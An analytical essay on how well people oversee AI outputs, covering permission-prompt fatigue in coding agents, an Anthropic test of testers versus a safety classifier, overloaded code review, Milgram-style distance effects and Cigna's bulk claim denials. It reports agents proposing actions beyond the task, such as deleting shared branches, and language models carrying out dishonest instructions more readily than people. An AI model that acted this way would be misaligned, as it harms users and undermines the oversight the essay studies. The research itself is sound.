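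Whether an expert relies on the AI too much or too little on average depends on how its reputation compares with its actual accuracy. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had reason to trust the AI after ten correct suggestions, but it then failed in 30% of cases. The Danish physicians had used dipsticks for years and had no such experience with the AI, which might explain why they discounted its equally accurate result. People are also more likely to agree with the AI when they see its answer first and, apparently, when its verdict is harsh.

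How well a reviewer can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones depends mostly on what she knows and can check. This is probably why experienced radiologists and physicians were less likely than beginners to accept wrong advice. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help her much, because it applies equally to every output. She needs evidence about the particular case, such as a finding that the AI's diagnosis can't explain.

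Some errors show few signs that anything is wrong. Ashoo divides checking an AI's medical answer into three tasks: confirming that the sources exist and contain what the AI claims, judging whether it has interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A physician can spot an invented reference in a minute. If every reference is genuine but the conclusion is wrong, she may have to read the studies and work out the answer herself, and few physicians have time to do that for each patient.

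## What happens when AI agents ask for approval faster than people can judge?

A software developer working with an AI agent may have to answer hundreds of requests for permission in a session, one for each step the agent wants to take. People who answer many similar requests tend to examine them less closely, which engineers call *approval fatigue*.

### What the developer has to judge

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, called a harness, that carries out the actions the model chooses. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the model proposes an action, such as running a command. The harness checks the action against its rules. In Claude Code, for example, reading or searching files needs no approval because it can't change anything. If no rule allows or blocks the action, the harness pauses and shows a permission prompt. The developer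 can approve the action once, refuse it or, in many cases, approve it and choose not to be asked about such actions again. The harness then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before a task is finished, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

To answer well, the developer needs to know what the command will do, whether it is part of what she asked for and whether she could undo it. The prompt often shows little of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. To judge the command, the developer would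 have to read that file.

Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the result. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a general command for changing files, so a user who chose it would have approved much more than this one edit.

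A command can also be easy to understand and still go beyond the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A developer expecting a deletion could easily approve this one.

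If a developer spends 20 seconds on each approval prompt, 100 prompts take 33 minutes. If she runs three agents and each asks once a minute, she has no time left for anything else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems fail. Unlike the brief signals a radar operator can miss, a request stays until the developer answers it. The agent does nothing in the meantime, so her work falls behind, and the quickest way to get it moving is to click "approve".

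### How developers answer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan covers many steps. If a task has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one, she has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of rejecting at least one. She could therefore reject plans more often than prompts while being equally critical of both. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

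Anthropic's earlier article reported an approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users reject has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may now propose fewer bad actions.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) in advance. Such a rule can be narrow, for example allowing a tool that tidies the layout of code. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. These percentages probably refer to all active users, since they add up to just under 49.5%. In that case, nearly half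 of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. If the percentages refer only to users with such rules, the share is about a quarter.

At some point, 62% of users had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, rules that forbid an action still apply when the prompts are off, but they protect only users who have written them.

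A standing permission can be sensible if it removes routine prompts and leaves the developer more attention for unusual ones, but many people seem to use it just to make the prompts go away. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of consent prompts, 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read them carefully.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions in advance, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). These counts can't show how often approving actions in advance leads to harm, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

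Developers describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they pay more attention when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One developer said he sometimes turns prompts off because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

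Doctors have had a similar problem for much longer. Hospital prescribing software warns them about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review of 17 papers by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides will have been correct, for example because the patient had taken both drugs for years without trouble. The highest figure is close to the approval rate in Claude Code, but permission prompts are probably harmless more often than drug alerts are. A drug alert appears because the software has found a specific reason for concern, whereas a permission prompt may appear simply because the agent wants to run a command.

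### One dangerous command

To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

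The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
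|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The two checks also tended to miss the same commands, which limited how much the testers added to the classifier. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the two checks' misses had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

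A person might add more in ordinary work. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees had asked for, and it missed about nine of them (17%). Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them. People working on their own projects do catch some dangerous actions, and the classifier might have allowed a few of those.

### How much of this is fatigue?

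Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

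The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Suppose half of the testers are careful and block 29% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the other half are hasty and block 5%. The average starts at 17%. If the hasty testers click through prompts faster and only they get past 50 prompts, the average among those who remain is 5%, even though no tester became less careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far, or whether the position of the dangerous command was random. Randomizing the position wouldn't by itself rule out this explanation if some testers never reached the later prompts.

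The testers also had little reason to worry, because a command that deletes everything in a test environment doesn't destroy any of their own work. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may therefore have read the dangerous command and decided that it didn't matter. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made some of them more careful.

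Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. It also chose the commands, and may have chosen ones that its classifier was good at recognising. These concerns don't make the testers' result wrong, and only a very large error in the test could have reduced a respectable score to 13.6%. But that figure is an estimate for paid testers in this set-up, and developers protecting their own files may do considerably better.

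People can do better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, based on prompts written in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass for $25. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They spent around eight seconds on each decision.

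Several things could explain why these people blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers. They could understand each request without technical knowledge, they had only 18 to answer, and more than a third of the requests were unwanted, so they had no time to learn that refusals were rarely necessary. The two studies also used different standards. Yan counted any action nobody had asked for as overreach, even if it was helpful. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which posed little danger. They blocked about two thirds of the requests for the other six overreaching actions.

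Yan's experiment also casts some doubt on whether people will examine prompts more carefully if they see fewer. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue after several hundred. But it suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't be enough if people find the remaining requests acceptable.

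Approving prompts without reading them carefully can even be reasonable. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading takes an extra 20 seconds per prompt but raises the chance of blocking a dangerous command from 14% to 60%. The developer then spends about 12 extra hours reading for each additional dangerous command she blocks. That is worth her time if such a command would typically have destroyed a database, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, although people are probably more likely to report serious losses.

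### Code review after output doubled

AI agents can overload code review as well as permission prompts, which cover actions an agent is about to take. Companies usually have another developer review finished code before it becomes part of the product. The author submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it, and approves it or asks for corrections.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 pull requests from a medium-sized software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

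The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers had risen only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

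For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had read the extra pull requests just as carefully, they would probably have found more to comment on, unless the code had become much better.

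People still scrutinized some AI-written code. After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. But the main change at the company He and colleagues studied was that more code bypassed human review or got only a silent approval.

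Similarly, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests in open-source AI projects were typically less likely than others to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code with little review probably account for much of the gap.

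He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality at the company. They describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. This shows that most of the extra code was reaching the product instead of piling up in a queue. But the merge rate is weak evidence of the code's quality, because the check that decides what gets merged had become more lenient.

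The revert rate is more informative. A revert undoes a merged change, usually because the change caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, when they should have risen if weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code. Bug fixes were also not disproportionately likely to follow soon after AI-written changes.

However, developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. Developers can also fix a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. After adopting AI, they each submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed constant, tripling the volume would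 mean about three times as many faults.

A flat revert rate could therefore mean that the company lost little when human reviews disappeared, either because those reviews caught few serious errors or because automated tools caught as many. It could also mean that errors those reviews would have caught are now undiscovered in the product. Planting errors, or having experts recheck code that no human had reviewed, would help to show which is true.

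## Does distance from the consequences lead people to treat others as items?

A developer can usually replace faulty code, but wrongly approving an AI output about a person, such as a recommendation to stop someone's benefits, may do irreversible harm. The reviewer may never meet the person affected. Reports on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to mark people as targets, and on automated insurance denials have raised the fear that reviewers in this position process people like items on a list.

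A reviewer can be distant from the consequences of a decision in several ways. A benefits officer may work 200 miles from the claimant. Several steps may separate her approval from the harm, as when she passes a file to a payment system, the system stops the money, and the claimant falls behind on the rent. She may see only a row in a spreadsheet or a risk score, rather than a face or a written account. She may also never hear what happened afterwards. These kinds of distance don't always occur together. An officer in the same building as the claimant may see only a score, while a drone operator on another continent may watch one man's house for days.

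### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he described as a study of learning. Each participant acted as a teacher and was told to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for his mistakes, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. When participants hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results of 21 of them, with 740 participants. Several versions varied the participant's distance from the learner or from the act of giving the shocks.

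| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner in the next room, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner in the next room, a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 (15%) |

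Obedience fell by 22.5 percentage points when the learner who cried out was in the same room instead of next door. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 44 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The learner had moved only a few feet, so distance itself is unlikely to explain the drop. The participant could now turn and look at him. When the learner was a friend or relative, very few participants went on giving shocks, even though the learner was in the next room, as far away as a stranger would have been.

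In Milgram's experiments, hearing the learner cry out through the wall made almost no difference to whether participants obeyed. Of his comparisons, this is the closest to telling a reviewer what her approvals lead to, and it gives little reason to expect that telling her would have much effect on its own. But an experimenter was urging the participants on while they heard the cries. A report of the consequences may have more effect on a reviewer when nobody is pressing her.

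Participants were most likely to continue when they only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks. In Haslam and colleagues' analysis, which adjusts for other differences between the versions, this arrangement raised the odds of continuing about ninefold (95% interval roughly 2.5 to 34). The other person was an actor who carried on without protest, so some participants may have followed his example. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because fewer participants continued in another version, where two actors urged the participant to keep giving the shocks himself (29 of 40, compared with 37 of 40 when someone else gave them).

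A reviewer who confirms a score is in a similar position, because a payment system or another department carries out the harmful action. Unlike Milgram's question-readers, she has explicit authority to stop it.

Distance seems to have weakened Milgram's participants' resistance to someone else's instructions, rather than making them want to hurt anyone. When they could choose the shock level themselves, with the learner in the next room, only one in 40 went to 450 volts. Distance may therefore matter most for reviewers whose managers already expect them to approve.

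Milgram ran the versions at different times, mostly with 40 people each. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb told Medical Xpress (2024) that the results may therefore differ for reasons other than physical distance. A newer obedience study he designed varied the arrangement of the room within a single experiment. Haslam and colleagues also note that many of Milgram's participants seem to have doubted the set-up. If the shocks were easier to doubt when the learner was out of sight, disbelief explains some of the apparent effect of distance.

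### Killing by remote control

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the effect of distance without an authority giving orders. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes the experiment, in which more than 330 students tried out a machine that supposedly ground up ladybugs but actually killed none. Some sat in the same room as the machine. Others operated it over Skype, and the researchers told them it was either elsewhere in California or in Virginia. All of them had to use it on at least two insects and could then stop whenever they liked.

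The students who worked remotely killed more, but it made little difference whether they thought the machine was in their own state or across the country. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rutchick and others repeated the experiment with two groups and analysed 205 students. Each student could kill up to ten ladybugs. Beyond the required two, the students in the same room killed 4.37 on average and the remote students killed 4.96. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval −0.09 to 0.46), which chance could easily explain (p = 0.19). But the remote students felt less bad about the killing, at 5.06 on a nine-point scale compared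 with 5.91 for the students in the same room.

The first experiment found a significant difference only in killing, and the second only in emotion. All four differences were in the expected direction, so the second study doesn't refute the first. The second sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one. If remoteness makes people kill more ladybugs, the effect is probably small.

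Katz and colleagues also examined why remoteness mattered. Remote students felt further from the insects and the machine, and people who felt further away reported less negative emotion. Remote students did not find the task significantly less vivid, think about it more abstractly or see more benefit in it. Students who felt less bad had also killed more, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a sign that bad feelings restrain killing. However, the researchers asked about emotions only after the task, so someone who had just killed ten ladybugs may have played down how much it upset her.

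The experiments varied only one of the things that separate a reviewer from the people she judges. Remote students could see and hear the machine, and they pressed the switch themselves. They were also told to kill, whereas a reviewer is told to prevent harm.

People usually know more about those who live nearby, have more in common with them and can help them more effectively. In five experiments reported in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann separated these factors from physical distance and found that distance alone did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help a stranger. Feeling obliged to help is different from refusing to harm, but the result agrees with the ladybug experiment, in which the extra miles to Virginia hardly mattered.

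### Letting a machine do the dishonest part

Machines can also put steps between a person and a wrong act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their experiments, people instructed a machine to do a task where cheating paid. The researchers varied how people gave instructions. Some could steer the machine only indirectly, by choosing the examples it learned from or setting it a general goal.

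People asked for more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do, according to *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, the preprint of the same research. For example, a shop owner can tell a tax program to keep the bill low without telling it to hide income, though he may be glad if it does. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, so it can't be due only to dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

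Köbis and colleagues report that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical written instructions. People did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of humans, so the main difference was in compliance. Rules that explicitly prohibited cheating in the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Dishonesty can therefore increase even if the people giving instructions are no less honest than before, because models carry out instructions that some human agents would refuse.

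These results suggest that vagueness matters more than the presence of a machine. A reviewer's screen can be vague in the same way. With a button marked "accept all above 0.8", she can stop 60 people's benefits without ever stating that she is doing so. A form could instead make her confirm "stop this person's payments". Köbis and colleagues studied people who started a task, not people who checked its results, so it is unclear whether such a form would make reviewers more careful.

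### Moral disengagement and the "moral buffer"

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the best-known explanation for results like these. People normally hold back from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways they avoid this self-condemnation while still doing the harm. They may describe the act in harmless-sounding words, shift responsibility to an authority or a group, ignore the consequences, or think of the victim as less than human.

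Each of these is easier at a distance. A benefits officer can call a cancelled payment an "adjustment" and tell herself that the model made the decision. If nobody reports back to her, she can ignore the consequences without trying, and she can read a score of 0.83 without thinking of the human being it describes.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, applied this idea to computers. She argued that an interface can act as a *moral buffer*, a layer that lets people distance themselves morally from their actions. The buffer makes moral disengagement easier because the screen makes the consequences feel remote and users begin to treat the computer as the one who decided.

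One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it to inform doctors' decisions about life support. If its predictions keep proving accurate, overworked staff may start to follow them by default, and a doctor can then feel that the computer turned off the life support. Cummings also describes a tool for planning missile strikes that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She feared the dog would make users feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

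Cummings presents no experiment of her own to test this argument. She supports the claim that people shift responsibility to computers with interviews of 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. She also cites an experiment in which people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator made fewer errors of automation bias. The experiment supports making people accountable, but it didn't vary how remote the consequences looked. She doesn't compare planners who worked with and without the cartoon dog.

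Her main evidence on remoteness comes from Milgram's experiments. She writes that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner and 35% when they could not. The 70% comes from the version in which participants held the learner's hand to the shock plate. When the learner was in the same room but participants did not touch him, 60% refused. Part of the effect she attributes to sight therefore came from touch.

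*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* found that people's brain activity during a virtual shooting task varied with the perspective from which they saw it. This suggests that the view on a screen affects how people process an act of violence, but it doesn't show that a different view would improve their decisions.

Bandura's account also does not fully fit the reviewer's job, because it explains how people do something they would otherwise condemn. Milgram's participants thought they were hurting someone, and the people who asked a machine to cheat wanted the money. A reviewer who approves a wrong output usually believes it is right. Distance would have to affect her by making her less willing to look for errors, which has to be measured differently from willingness to harm.

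Distance can also affect decisions without changing anyone's morals. Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015), in *Making Decisions From a Distance*, point out that people who work through technology lack context about the person they are deciding about. However much an officer cares about a claimant, she has no way to know from his file alone that he can't read the forms, which she might have noticed in person.

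### Drone crews

Drone crews kill from thousands of miles away by looking at a screen. If distance alone led them to treat people as items, the work should trouble them little. Otto and Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011. They found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and both groups had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole (Psychiatric News, 2013).

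These low rates may be misleading, because a pilot with a mental health diagnosis can lose permission to fly and so has a reason not to seek help. In Air Force records up to 2019, the other members of drone crews, such as camera operators, received PTSD diagnoses 32% more often than people in other Air Force jobs, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics (95% interval 15% to 52%).

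Some American drone personnel have clearly not come to regard everyone on the screen as an item. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports on a survey of 715 who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15%, or about 44 people, had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for those who worked more than 50 hours a week, and for those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders or more often felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths.

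Long surveillance may explain why. *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, by Kelly, quotes Otto's remarks from the New York Times that drone pilots may watch the same piece of ground for days and then see the carnage, while pilots of manned aircraft leave as soon as they can. A drone operator can learn when a man leaves for work and which children play outside his house, while a bomber pilot may see nothing of the people below despite being physically much closer to them. Katz and colleagues also suggest that a sniper or remote operator may come to see an enemy differently after learning about his routines and relationships.

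Other evidence suggests that distance does protect crews to some extent. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a survey in which about 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of PTSD, compared with estimates of 12–17% for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. But those veterans had also been in danger, which is a major cause of PTSD, so the gap can't show how much easier it is to kill someone seen on a screen.

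Responsibility may matter more than what crews see. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, report that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only do surveillance. The researchers were reviewing other people's studies, and they call some of this evidence preliminary. People who don't fire can also be distressed. Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of the intelligence analysts who support remote operations suffer mental health injuries. The work of analysts who study video for others to act on is closer to AI review than a pilot's work is.

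None of these studies measured whether crews who felt more for the people they watched made fewer mistakes. An operator's distress after a strike shows that she cares about the outcome, but not how carefully she checked the target beforehand. The comparison with office work is also limited, because a benefits officer with 80 files to clear may spend two minutes on each claimant's data and never see the result.

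### What years of the same work might do

Over time, a reviewer might stop thinking about the people her files describe. Burnout research calls a similar change *depersonalisation*, which means treating the people one serves as impersonal objects. *Workforce mental health as health security infrastructure* describes burnout as a combination of emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation and reduced professional efficacy, brought on by chronic stress at work.

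Researchers usually measure depersonalisation with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that asks, for example, how often people feel that they treat those in their care as objects, or that the job is making them callous. The depersonalisation score therefore depends on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit.

Burnout is evidence against the idea that distance alone makes people callous, since nurses and emergency workers can become depersonalised while touching and talking to patients every day. If chronic stress is the cause, an unmanageable queue could make a reviewer callous even if every file included a photograph and a life story. According to Xue and colleagues, preliminary evidence suggests that drone operators who carry out strikes have more burnout than those who only watch. Greater involvement in the consequences may both keep people careful and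 wear them down.

Comparing new and experienced staff is a poor way to measure this change. Suppose a tenth of reviewers become severely depersonalised each year and most of them resign. The experienced staff who remain will look compassionate, although the job has damaged many of their former colleagues. Researchers have to question the same reviewers repeatedly, including those who leave, to find out how the work affects people.

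A high depersonalisation score also doesn't prove that someone misses errors. Cummings accepts that doctors, police officers and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs. A radiologist may think of her scans as items and still read every one thoroughly, while a colleague who imagines each patient's family may be too upset after finding several cancers to concentrate on the next scan. Detachment is harmful when it makes a reviewer stop looking, which the questionnaire does not measure.

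### Bringing the person into view

If the display makes people seem like items, a better display might reverse the effect. A Nautilus article describes three experiments by Iyad Rahwan, who worked with Köbis, and his colleagues. Participants played the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has to accept the split. In two experiments, players saw a clear or blurred picture of their partner. In the third, they talked by video call with clear or blurred faces. People kept more of the money when their partner's face was blurred.

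Distance may also affect how people see colleagues. *The Impact of Telecommuting on the Objectification of the Workplace* found that working remotely rather than face to face made people more likely to treat co-workers as objects, and that feeling psychologically distant accounted for part of the effect.

Hospitals could apply the same idea by attaching a patient's photograph to a scan. The blur experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured generosity, not accuracy. A player who sees a face can be kinder by handing over more money, but a photograph helps a radiologist find a tumour only if it makes her search longer or more thoroughly. That benefit might fade once every scan has a photograph and she stops noticing them.

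A photograph can also change decisions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a system recommends stopping the benefits of 1,000 people, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who sees only files catches 25 of the errors and rejects 63 of the 950 correct recommendations. If she also saw photographs, she might feel sorry for the claimants and so require less evidence before rejecting a recommendation. She could then catch 35 errors, but if she were no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, she would also reject about 156 correct ones. If the photographs instead made her read the files more closely, she could catch 35 errors and still reject only 63 correct recommendations.

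Only the second result would mean higher sensitivity, and a hospital or welfare office that counted only the errors caught could not tell the two results apart. It should also check whose cases the reviewer catches errors in, because a face reveals age, sex and ethnicity, and she may check more carefully for people who resemble her.

### Which distance matters most

The evidence that physical distance matters is weak. Students who thought they were killing insects in Virginia behaved much like those who thought the insects were in California, and in Nagel and Waldmann's experiments, distance alone did not change people's sense of obligation. Moving a reviewer closer to the people she judges would probably achieve little if her screen still showed her the same things.

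There is stronger evidence that the number of steps between act and harm matters. Nearly all of Milgram's participants continued when someone else gave the shocks, and people asked for more cheating when they did not have to spell it out. I think this is the most important kind of distance for reviewers, because approving a recommendation is an indirect act. How the person appears to the reviewer seems nearly as important, given the results with blurred faces and the drone crews who came to know the people they watched. The effect of hearing about outcomes is harder to judge. The learner's cries had little effect in Milgram's experiment, and in the experiments on rare targets, feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report a target.

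This ranking is tentative because it compares shocks, insects, money and air strikes. None of the experiments described here measured how many errors people caught when checking AI outputs about individuals. A direct test would give reviewers identical files with planted errors and vary one thing at a time, such as whether they see a face or a score, whether they write out the decision or click "accept", and whether they hear what happened to earlier cases. It would have to run for months, because reviewers may stop noticing a photograph within a week.

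## How carefully have institutions reviewed automated decisions about people?

Institutions rarely publish how long reviewers spend on a case or how often reviewers change the result. Most of what the public knows comes from leaked documents, unnamed insiders and lawsuits, which are more likely to expose bad review than good. The best-documented cases therefore show how superficial human review can be, but not how common superficial review is.

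### Cigna's bulk denials

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before refusing to pay on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, checks claims for some cheaper tests and treatments with software called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), which compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's policy accepts the combination, the company pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who signs the denial.

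In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal documents and former employees, one of whom said doctors could sign 50 denials in ten seconds.

Cigna's response differs from ProPublica's account on almost every point. Cigna gave it in a public statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, and in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025).

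| | ProPublica's documents and sources | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor saw | No patient records, and claims without such basic details as gender | The procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim |
| Time per claim | 1.2 seconds on average | Calls the figure inaccurate but gives no other |
| Purpose | To refuse claims that Cigna used to pay | To pay routine claims faster and identify those it need not cover |
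| Technology | An algorithm | Simple code-matching, with no algorithm or AI |

The last disagreement matters little here, because a doctor who signs whatever a lookup table produces is rubber-stamping as much as one who does the same with a neural network.

Neither side has said how often a doctor refused to sign. The closest figure is for appeals, which Cigna expected from only 5% of patients, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. If the former employees are right, the other 285,000 denials would have stood without a Cigna doctor opening the patient's file.

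Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Nobody has published a recheck of a random sample of denials, so it is unclear how many others were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, maintains that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

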